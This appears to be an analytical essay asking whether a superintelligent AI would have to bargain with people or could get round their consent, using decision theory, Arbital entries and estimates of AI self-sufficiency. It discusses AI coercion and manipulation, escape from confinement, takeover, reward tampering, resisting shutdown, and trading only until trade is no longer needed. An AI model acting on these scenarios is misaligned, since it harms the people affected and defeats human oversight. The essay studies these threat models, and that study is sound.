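One objection is to the definition's preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Another problem is that the definition averages performance over every computable world, while people are interested in this one. The agent with the best average need not be the best at getting zinc on Earth, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a more specialised system might outperform AIXI on a particular set of tasks.

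Which agent is best also depends on how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that spends 80 rounds experimenting, at 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter deal with this by building the time preference into each environment's rewards. Time preference matters for bargaining because an impatient agent may buy zinc today when a patient one would spend ten years developing its own mine.

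### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object to perfect rationality as a standard because thinking takes time. A chess program can in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but this may take 10^50 times too long, and the program would lose on the clock. Their alternative is a bounded-optimal agent, which runs whichever of the programs its machine can run has the highest expected performance in a stated set of environments.

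A best program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory playing tournament chess. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs is finite, about 2 to the power of 67 million. At least one of them has the best results, but nobody knows which. For much simpler machines, such as a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives, Russell and Subramanian can find the best program and prove it is the best.

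Which decision rule is best depends heavily on the deadline. In one of their numerical examples, a machine can decide by one of three rules. The fast rule takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the middle one takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the machine always has 10 seconds, it should use the slow rule, and if it always has 4, it should use the fast one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within the 10 seconds, the slow rule used alone is worth only 0.21 on average, because it often fails to finish, while the middle rule used alone is worth 0.25.

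The same reasoning applies to the AI on a sealed test machine that engineers will switch off in an hour. The best program for that machine may be one that makes a decent offer in the first few minutes. A program that would take until next week to find a brilliant escape plan is worse, even if it seems more intelligent.

Limits can even change whether agents cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player always gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When two players with unlimited reasoning ability play it for a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is betrayal throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that players with limited memory can reach a stable outcome in which they essentially cooperate. So the best limited agent won't necessarily act like a less competent version of an unlimited one.

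Hutter also offers a limited version of AIXI that is at least as intelligent, in his sense, as any agent whose program stays within a given length and a given time per decision. But it needs far more time than those agents, and each extra bit of permitted length doubles the time it needs. For programs of up to 100 bits, it would take about 10^30 times as long as they do. It is therefore not the best agent for any fixed machine, since a machine just fast enough to run those agents would be too slow to run it.

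### An agent with nothing to unplug

Hutter models AIXI and its environment as two separate machines. Each reads what the other sends and has a working memory that the other cannot access. People in the environment can lie to AIXI, give it low rewards, or stop sending it signals. Leike and Hutter suggest that this last case could be interpreted as AIXI's death. People cannot slow its thinking or edit its memory, and in the model it has no chips for them to confiscate.

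Any real agent consists of parts that others can damage or withhold. It runs on computers in a building, and somebody supplies the electricity. If the company that owns the building can cut the agent's computing power in half, the agent's future ability to think may depend on what the company agrees to. AIXI's ability to think is never at risk in this way, so a proof that AIXI is optimal doesn't show how an agent should protect that ability or what it should give up to keep it.

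The separation also limits which worlds AIXI can consider. AIXI considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself, so none of them contains AIXI or, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, a second AIXI. If two such agents bargained over a mine, neither could consider the world they were actually in. This would not prevent AIXI from bargaining with people, provided that a computer could in principle simulate them. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and others have extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

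AIXI also receives its rewards from outside. Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its own rewards, because a perfect agent could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A real AI might be able to tamper with the equipment that records its rewards. If it did, it would want zinc only to the extent that zinc helped keep the equipment running. Such an agent differs from the paperclip maker, whose goal concerns the world rather than a reward signal.

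### Four readings of "most capable possible agent"

The phrase can mean at least four things, and they have very different consequences for negotiation.

"Most capable possible agent" can mean the best agent given fixed hardware and starting resources. This extends Russell and Subramanian's idea from the computer to everything else the agent starts with. Whether such an agent bargains depends on its hardware and resources. In the earlier example, the owners would accept no less than 100 for their zinc, and mining the same amount elsewhere would cost the AI 130. If the AI can't steal the zinc, the best possible agent buys it. If the AI started with better digging machines, so that mining cost 80, the best possible agent would mine instead.

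"Most capable possible agent" can also mean the best agent that physics allows, with whatever hardware suits it. Genewein and colleagues list some of the limits: signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and building things takes time and materials. Even within these limits, there may be no single best agent. A computer as large as the Earth could store far more than a small one, but a signal would need about a twenty-fifth of a second to cross it, so the small one might be better at tasks that require quick reactions. An agent that could exist also may not be one that could develop from where things stand now. Physics may permit an agent with a continent of factories, but an AI that starts in a rented data centre would still have to acquire them, and it might have to make agreements to do so. Genewein and colleagues add that the known limits rarely settle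 whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, so these limits do not establish whether it could find a way around human consent.

A third possibility is the best agent without computational limits, and AIXI is the standard example. Even with unlimited computation, the agent can only choose from a fixed list of actions and learn what its observations reveal. Suppose AIXI can only send offers to one mine owner, who delivers zinc only if she likes the price. A computer could simulate her, so this environment counts towards the score. Even an agent that knew it was in this environment could do no better than to make her an offer she was happy to accept. The case is artificial, but it shows that an agent with infinite computing power can still need an agreement.

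Finally, the phrase can mean an agent able to do anything at all. Premise 3 is true of this agent by definition, because it can get the zinc without anyone's consent. No deal could offer it more, since it could bring about the same result directly, without giving anything up. It might still choose to buy the zinc, as it would lose nothing by doing so. It would need people's consent only if its goal included their free agreement, such as wanting them to part with their zinc willingly, because forced or faked consent isn't free.

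No serious author defends this last reading as a description of AI, and Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explicitly reject it. On the other three readings, the most capable possible agent may still do best by making a deal, so premises 3 and 4 need support from facts about the agent's actual situation.

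## Whether greater capability guarantees a way around human consent

The best possible agent in a given situation may still need people's consent, but a clever agent can also change its situation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) calls intelligent agency "an extremely powerful force" and describes creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves as "playing with fire". The strongest argument that enough capability guarantees a way around consent is that a superintelligence would choose at least as well as anyone could advise it to, and that the real world would offer it routes nobody has thought of. This argument doesn't depend on any particular plan.

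### Agents whose mistakes nobody can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines efficiency relative to an observer and within a domain, such as chess or share prices. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but if you had good reason to think its estimate would be 10% too high, it could use the same reasoning to correct it. Prices in busy stock markets come close to this standard. They are sometimes badly wrong, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in a large company's share price over the next month.

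Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to plans. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plan always serves its goals at least as well as any plan you can think of, given its options. Suppose someone predicts that an efficient paperclip maker will buy zinc for 120, and you notice that it could mine the same amount for 110. You should then expect it not to buy, but you can't be sure it will mine, because it may know of a better option. If it buys anyway, you have misjudged one of the plans. Perhaps the mine floods every spring, or the seller includes cheap steel in the deal.

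A chess program from 1985 might lose to a decent amateur and have visible quirks, such as moving its queen more often than necessary. An amateur cannot find such quirks in a program from 2015. The amateur can explain its pawn moves only by saying that they probably lead to a win, and if a move looks bad, the amateur has probably misjudged it. Arbital limits this claim to ordinary players, because some apparent mistakes by programs of that time could be real mistakes.

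According to Arbital, there are no known instrumentally efficient agents outside such narrow domains. Companies certainly aren't efficient in this sense, because a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* recommends picturing the paperclip maker as a mindless machine. The machine checks how many paperclips would exist in the future for each signal it could send, then sends the signal that leads to the most. People would have to work out whether trading really leads to more paperclips, and wouldn't try to talk the machine into it.

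The time-machine metaphor exaggerates what a real AI could do. The time machine could break a 4096-bit encryption key instantly, because one of its possible signals is the right key, whereas a real AI would need some way to find the key. Arbital therefore recommends the metaphor for thinking about how an efficient agent chooses, but warns against using it to judge how much the agent could achieve. In the five-premise argument, the metaphor illustrates premise 2, that the agent finds the best available route, but does not support premise 3, that one of those routes avoids consent.

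### Looking for plans that suit us

Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* describes a mistake people make about AI. They start with a plan that suits them, then look for reasons why it would produce the most paperclips, and may sincerely believe those reasons. The article compares this to an employee who wants a raise and may argue that higher salaries would be good for the company. If the boss suggests spending the money on computers instead, the employee finds reasons why computers wouldn't help much.

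Arbital's reply is that for any plan that is nice for people, there will generally be another that is not nice and produces more paperclips. The AI is not looking for reasons to be nice, so on this view it will keep searching until it finds that other plan.

Arbital gives the example of trade, where people could be useful to the AI as partners, but it could make more paperclips by taking them apart and using their atoms to build better producers. In another example, people might suggest that the AI keep them alive because their varied lives could give them useful ideas. The AI could instead store the information in their brains, then simulate a much wider variety of agents and circumstances.

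Arbital suggests imagining how many paperclips an agent could make by converting every galaxy within reach, and then asking how a nice plan could produce more. This test is hard to pass for any plan that leaves people a large share of the universe forever. It is easier for a plan that involves agreements only at the beginning, because an AI in a rented data centre cannot start converting galaxies tomorrow, and buying what it needs from people might be its quickest way to start.

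Arbital also recommends studying evolutionary biology. Before the 1960s, biologists often argued that natural selection would lead to results people find nice, such as animals limiting their own reproduction to protect their environment. Those arguments failed because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. But selection has produced flowers that feed bees, because the bees spread their pollen. The lesson is to work out which behaviour brings an advantage, and sometimes that is cooperation.

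Pessimists can make the employee's mistake too. Someone who expects disaster may stop searching after finding a plan that kills everyone, but an efficient agent would keep looking, and the next plan it considered might be a deal. Efficiency supports only the second step of Arbital's reply, that the AI will find the better plan. The first step, that a better plan without people's consent generally exists, is a claim about the world. Arbital's two examples make that claim plausible for an AI that can already take people apart and simulate their replacements, but most of the dispute is about AIs that cannot yet do this.

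### Routes nobody has thought of

There may be a way for the AI to get the zinc without an agreement even if people cannot think of one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a beginner, who cannot imagine everything it might do there. The beginner can still easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability of AI.

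An agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Yudkowsky points out that a less competent system may search through options people rarely consider, and he thinks this explains many anecdotes about programs doing unexpected things. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence that an AI could defeat anyone.

A stronger form of uncontainability arises when the agent knows facts that people don't. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 10th century trying to cool a house. They might think of moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would not expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. Similarly, a superintelligence might have a plan for getting zinc that people wouldn't recognise as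 a plan even if they saw it.

Whether such plans are likely depends on the domain. *rich domain* defines a domain as rich if it has too many irregular possibilities for people to find all the best strategies, and its known rules don't let them easily exclude outcomes. The abstract game of tic-tac-toe is not rich, but a real game may be. Yudkowsky imagines a program that turns some of its computer's circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. *real is rich* gives similar examples for chess, including bribing the referees, drugging the opponent and switching pieces while nobody is looking. It claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all anyone knows.

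Human psychology is a strong candidate for an area where a more capable agent could find a way around human consent. People have many weaknesses that nobody fully understands, and the ones already exploited often came as a surprise. An AI might therefore find a way to manipulate the mine owner who has sworn never to sell. Chemistry is much better understood, so people can be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. *Strong uncontainability* also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilizations. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be even harder to explain, which is weak evidence that not even the most powerful agents can do it.

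Some difficult problems aren't rich either. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a problem whose solution is a peak in the middle of a flat plain, so failed attempts give no clue about which way to go. A superintelligence might do no better than a person at such a problem. Guessing a strong password is roughly this kind of problem, although stealing it from its owner is not.

A failed search for a way around human consent is stronger evidence that none exists in a well-understood domain than in a rich one. Suppose, with invented figures, that you start with a 50% belief that the AI has some way around the owners, and you search hard for one and find nothing. In a well-understood domain, where you would have found an existing route nine times out of ten, your estimate should fall to about 9%. In a rich domain, where you would have found it only one time in ten, it should fall only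 to about 47%. If you had started at 5% in the rich domain, you would end at about 4.5%. The failed search doesn't raise the estimate in either domain, so someone who thinks a route probably exists needs other evidence.

History is one source of such evidence, and it gives us good reason to expect surprises. People in the 10th century could not have known the limits of what people in the 20th would be able to do, and we have no strong reason to think that ours is the first generation to know all the real laws of nature. The air conditioner example also shows that a plan may need much more than knowledge. An engineer who travelled back to the 10th century knowing exactly how to build one would still have no refrigerant, compressor or electricity, and would probably need the help of a great many people to get them. Even *strong uncontainability*, by definition, requires both that the agent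 can think of the unfamiliar strategies and that it has options that give it access to them.

### One agent in two situations

Suppose a superintelligence can trade with people, coerce them or act without involving them. The numbers in this invented example measure how well each option serves its goal, with all drawbacks and risks included.

| Route | Without its own factories | With its own factories |
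|---|---|---|
| Trade with people | 60 | 60 |
| Coerce people | 40 | 40 |
| Go it alone | 5 | 90 |
| Best choice | Trade | Go it alone |

The AI is equally capable in both columns. It knows the same facts, reasons equally well and makes no identifiable mistake. Yet it negotiates only when it has no factories. Even without factories, it could coerce people successfully, so premise 3 is true in both columns. Premise 4, that bypass serves the goal better than every acceptable agreement, is true only in the second column.

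Let D be the value to the AI of the best deal that people would freely accept, and B the value of its best way around their consent. The AI negotiates if D is greater than B. An efficient agent does at least as well as the best deal or way around consent that people can identify, but its efficiency doesn't determine whether D or B is greater.

A defender of the argument can correctly point out that greater capability would increase B, the value of acting without human consent. A better engineer needs less equipment to build a factory, and a better manipulator can get more out of people without their consent. But greater capability can also increase D, the value of trade, because an AI that designs better medicines has more to sell. If new engineering skill raised B from 5 to 50 and D from 60 to 110, the AI would have more reason to trade, because the gap in favor of trade would grow from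 55 to 60. Greater capability would guarantee a way around human consent only if B overtook D at some point and stayed higher.

The AI could also use trade to get from the first column to the second. Suppose the figures are paperclips per year, and three years of trade earnings would buy the AI its own factories. Over 20 years, trading throughout would give it 1,200 paperclips, while buying the factories would give it none for three years and then 90 a year, for a total of 1,530. Over five years, trading throughout would give it more, 300 compared with 180, and the two totals would be equal after nine years. An efficient agent that cared about the next 20 years would therefore negotiate for three years and then stop, unless people foresaw this and refused to sell it the factories.

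### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

Some versions of the argument are circular. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls an AI "sufficiently advanced" if it is smart enough that we need to start thinking about whatever difficulty is under discussion. If the difficulty is that the AI no longer needs anyone's consent, then "a sufficiently advanced AI would not need consent" is true by definition. It doesn't establish whether anyone could build such an AI or how capable it would have to be.

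Yudkowsky's own example avoids the problem because he states separately what the AI would need. An AI probably won't try to stop people from switching it off until it knows that it has an off-switch and that being off would keep it from achieving its other goals. Researchers can investigate whether a particular AI knows these things. Someone who argues that an AI could do without consent would likewise have to specify what it would need, such as its own factories or a way to manipulate their owners.

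The definition of efficiency is not circular in this way, since it does not mention consent, but it may assume too much. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one contributor defends efficiency as an extremely plausible result of enough cognitive power, but concedes that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Another tries to derive it from the assumptions that an AI corrects every bias it knows it has and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. Such an AI could then predict any error that people could predict, and would already have corrected it. This argument gives some reason to expect efficiency from an AI that is better than people at every task, including predicting its own errors, but no reason to think that the AI's plan will avoid consent, because a plan to buy zinc can also be free of predictable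 errors.

Phrases such as "arbitrarily powerful" are similarly ambiguous. Christiano (2015) asked Yudkowsky whether the phrase included a dumb search with enormous computing power, or required the agent to use its resources very efficiently. They were discussing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Christiano preferred the second reading, partly because any physical system probably has limited resources. Yudkowsky replied by comparing a paperclip maker with other agents "with equivalent resources". In this sense, an agent with very few resources can still be as capable as any other.

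### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the difference by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes largely from other people's intelligence, in the form of knowledge, machines, banks and a society that lets him use them.

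An AI could read much of that knowledge on the internet, but society might not give it everything else Bob has. It may have no right to own property or sign contracts, and its owners may keep whatever it earns. Grace also doubts that an entity somewhat smarter than a person could quickly invent much better technology than everyone else has. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann.

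Grace lists other evidence that intelligence is not an overwhelming advantage. Elephants do not rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also answers the objection that humans are too nearly equal in ability for comparisons among them to show much about far smarter agents. The gap between the best and worst human chess players, she says, is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while she has seen estimates of between 400 and 2,800 for the gap between amateur play and random moves.

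In a simple model by Christiano, small advantages also matter little. Two AI projects race to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Productivity typically varies by a factor of two either way for reasons nobody controls, so a project with a 5% disadvantage still has about a 48% chance of winning. To have a 99% chance, a project would need to be roughly ten times as productive as its rival. A large enough lead almost guarantees victory, but only because productivity alone decides the race in this model.

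Grace also asks how much room there is for improvement. Forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and because weather is chaotic, an AI probably couldn't predict it much further ahead than people can. In a contest there may be plenty of room, but opponents can improve too. People may have their own AI advisers, so that brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers. A good adviser could make a mine owner much harder to trick.

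Her evidence is most convincing for AIs only a little better than people, which is what she means by "superhuman". She accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with each other, the same advantages that made Bob more powerful than Alice. She thinks they probably could take over the world, at least in this century, if their combined ability matched that of a million present-day civilizations. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

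Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* is much more confident that skill can make up for a lack of resources. It suggests that just as a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite giving them a two-stone head start, a powerful enough AI might take over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, talk its way out of confinement through a restricted channel, or defeat all the world's armies with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. The entry offers no evidence for these conjectures, and the Go comparison shows only that a better player can overcome some handicaps. The AI also starts with something in every example, whether money, a person to talk to, or a laboratory machine. If an AI could do so much with so little, B would exceed D in almost any situation.

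Taking over the world might not be worthwhile even for an AI that could do it. Grace notes that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but would take so much effort that it isn't worth considering. She accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI, but asks how much easier. The gain would also depend on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would gain much more than Grace would, while one that needed only a truckload of zinc might gain almost nothing.

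### Agents of intermediate ability

A reader commenting on Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* accuses its author, whom the reader takes to be Yudkowsky, of equivocating between the view that researchers should focus on extremely powerful agents and the view that most of the difficulty comes from AI that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The reader adds that the author often describes the hardest safety problems as those of agents that are not yet efficient.

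Only an efficient agent can be counted on to follow a plan at least as good as any that people can see. An AI of intermediate capability might overlook a way around human consent that people could see. Grace describes systems that consist of a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if in the hallway, go north". Such a system could tidy a house reliably without searching for a new way to do it. An AI that had learned to buy zinc this way might keep buying it after theft became the better option.

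But an AI can avoid negotiating without being efficient. Human swindlers bypass consent every day, and none of them is efficient. In the discussion of Arbital's entry on efficiency, a critic accepts that an efficient superintelligence could produce many interesting effects, but thinks weaker systems could produce almost all of them too. *Advanced agent properties* likewise describes efficiency as sufficient but not necessary for finding any alternative to cooperation that people could see.

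An intermediate AI may bypass people even when it has no good reason to. In the situation without factories, an efficient agent would choose trade, worth 60, over coercion, worth 40. An intermediate AI might overestimate its chances of getting away with coercion and try it, which would harm the people it threatened and set back its own goal. Evidence that trade is the best option is therefore more reassuring about an efficient agent than about one that makes mistakes.

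### Planning for a route that may not exist

Nobody knows all of a superintelligence's options, so nobody can prove either that it would have to negotiate or that it would not. There may be forms of manipulation that nobody has imagined, but there may also be unknown defences against them, and unknown deals that would suit the AI better than any theft. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether engineers could confine an AI to a computer so thoroughly that it had no interesting options, and whether their confidence in the confinement should be closer to 20% or to 80% under the best conditions and without any rich channel of communication.

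People responsible for safety have good reason to prepare for the possibility that a superintelligence could find a way around human consent. *rich domain* says they "have to assume" that a smarter intelligence could exploit "the tiniest loophole" in their reasoning. They may lose everything if they overlook such a route, whereas preparing for one that doesn't exist wastes some money and effort.

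Such an assumption can be wise even when it is probably false. Suppose the mine owners think there is a 10% chance that the AI has some unknown way to steal their zinc, which is worth 100 to them. Storing the zinc at several sites would cost 3 and halve what the AI could take. They should do it, because it would cut their expected loss from 10 to 5. They should also be ready to discuss a price, because an AI that cannot steal the zinc may offer to buy it.

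## What a superintelligence would still need from people

People could refuse to supply an AI with things besides zinc. AI systems today run on chips that people made, in buildings that people repair, with electricity from power stations that people operate. Better thinking alone would meet some of these needs. For example, an AI that found a way to run twice as many copies of itself on the same chips would gain as much as if someone had built it a second data centre. Other needs would remain until somebody built new machines, however good the plans were.

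### An AI population without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) suggests a test for when AI would no longer need people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. She counts the chips, the factories that make them, the power stations and the robots as parts of the population. Knowing how to run a power station is therefore not enough, because if people still did all the work there and the AI had few robots, it might lose its electricity before it could build more.

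According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on just to keep running. They could multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, but after that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations for them. If they kept growing, they would also cause shortages and pollution that they would need new science to overcome.

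In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to do this work, though nobody has counted them. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, discusses the question with her and does not dispute the figure.

A later post in Planned Obsolescence points out that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. Tractors and harvesters, for example, can't farm without people. Removing the machines would probably cut farm output by well over 90% too, because people and machines depend on each other. An AI could therefore do nearly all the work in a sector, and the sector would still produce nothing if the people left.

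### From human workers with earpieces to robot factories

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages through which an AI economy might stop needing human labour. They call their estimates rough.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Factory workers wear cameras and microphones, and the AI watches each of them work and gives advice. This needs no new robots, so it could begin soon after AI became good enough at thinking. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three effects. If AI brought average workers and firms up to the level of the best, workers might become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as office workers whose thinking was no longer useful joined them. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. In their summary of *The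 industrial explosion*, they suggest that this gain could happen within a few years.

In the discussion of *The industrial explosion*, a reader passed on David Manheim's criticism that the estimate of the first of these effects may be far too low. Davidson and Hadshar assume that productivity follows a bell curve, but a few workers may be many times better than average. Such a gap would raise the estimate only if an AI could teach the other workers what makes those few so good.

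An AI at this stage would need more manual workers than anyone employs today, and Davidson and Hadshar think these workers' wages might rise. So people's bargaining position could improve for a while, even though nobody would need their ideas any more.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and more factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double with present-day technology and plenty of AI to control them.

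- The first method uses American manufacturing. In 2022 it produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and machines, so it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it has. Better control by AI might make this two to four times faster, which gives a year or less.
- The second method uses a single robot. A manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive would earn six times that, $240,000, and would pay back a price of $100,000 in five months. New factories are expensive, especially if they have to go up quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because the robot's makers would no longer have to pay people to think.

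They trust the first method more. At another point in the note they give "a few years" as the likely starting pace.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar, using cost records from other industries, expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years, there are 512 times as many robots as at the start.

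The third stage uses nanotechnology, very small machines that build things to order, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. One reader objected that animals set only a lower bound on what is possible, and that a designed machine might double faster.

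All of this assumes that no essential material runs short and that people don't choose to stop. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that they extrapolated only the cost of robots. If factories or power lines got cheaper more slowly, they would slow everything else down.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one owns. Binder replaced the human workers in these tables with robots and chips, then calculated how fast the system could grow if it reinvested all its output. It doubled about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output went to human consumption instead, it doubled every 20 months. The present economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths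 of what it produces and extra factories are no use without extra workers.

Getting started would take longer. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in two. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, and more people might work in factories during the boom than before it.

He also considers what happens if machines never learn to do one task in twenty. People could leave the other nineteen to machines and all work on that one, so production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. As Binder argues, this is a good reason to think that a few tasks machines can't do would not prevent an industrial explosion. But an AI economy twenty times the size of today's would still depend on people, and might stop completely if they went on strike.

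### When this could happen

These growth rates apply only once AI can do every kind of work the economy needs, and Binder writes that current systems are not close to that. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

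They disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes that today's humanoid robots are not very useful because their control software is poor, which better AI would fix. Binder agrees with her about the hardware. He notes that operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, so a machine with a capable controller can do skilled work. Lee doubts that robot hands are good enough and worries even more about repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Binder's example does not address the repair problem, because human technicians maintained the remote manipulators.

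Lee is cautious because of his experience with a simpler machine. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He expects that, for a long time, people will still do the last 1 to 5% of many jobs, such as carrying parts to a machine bolted to the floor.

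Cotra replies that the AI might not need humanoid robots, because it could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks developing it might take decades. If Cotra is right, the AI would need far fewer people for a much shorter time, though it would still need a laboratory and someone to work in it at the start.

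### Experiments and trade secrets

Besides labour, people have knowledge that an AI may lack. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

An AI can't work out by reasoning alone which setting stops a particular machine from jamming if several settings fit everything it has read. It could ask the technician, who could name a price. It could also watch her work or try different settings, which would ruin some chips. The cameras in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage would record exactly the knowledge that makes a skilled worker hard to replace, and that knowledge is worth most before anyone records it. Binder reports that engineers already train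 robots on recordings of people operating machines by hand.

Experiments also take time. Davidson and Hadshar expect progress in some technologies to speed up only after the industrial explosion has begun, because researchers will lack the physical equipment for experiments until then. A superintelligence could choose its experiments better than people do and run many at once. To find out whether a new alloy will last five years in a mine, it might devise a test that takes a week, but if no such test exists, it has to wait five years. In the meantime it needs a laboratory and electricity, which it may have to get from people, although the wait itself doesn't require anyone's consent.

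### Chaos and the game of pinball

Some questions have answers that no one could work out in advance. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in how it starts soon grow into large ones. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger calculates how quickly this happens to a ball bouncing between three discs of radius R, with a gap of at least L between any two.

1. Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of the disc's centre. It strikes the disc at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
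2. If b is off by a small amount db, the angle is off by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its direction is twice as large, 2dθ.
4. It travels at least L before it hits the next disc. By then it is off by at least L × 2dθ, which equals 2L db / (R cos θ).
5. Since cos θ is never more than 1, the new error is at least 2L/R times the old one.

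With Jeffrey Heninger's figures, R is 2 cm and L is 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disc may miss it. Measuring more carefully would not help much, because in quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

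Better instruments help surprisingly little. If someone knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre, their prediction would be off by more than a disc's radius after four bounces. Atomic precision, a million times finer, would extend the prediction by only eight bounces.

Heninger concludes that chaotic systems limit how skilled anyone can be, even a superintelligence. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* on the forum LessWrong replied that a calculation about a ball with no player cannot show how well anyone could play. Heninger's own description of expert players partly supports this objection. Experts catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps where they know what it will do, so they score well by keeping it out of the chaotic part of the table. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the same point about the weather, which people cannot forecast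 far ahead but can still prepare for. An AI that could not tell whether a storm would hit its data centre next month could strengthen the roof.

AI Impacts also reports a broader argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that great skill helps mostly with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and that in the long term no one can do better than follow rules of thumb. If so, a superintelligence might not run a country much better than people do over fifty years, but it could still win a week-long struggle. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what such an AI could do, but argues that it could still outsmart humanity. People, after all, came to dominate other animals without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead.

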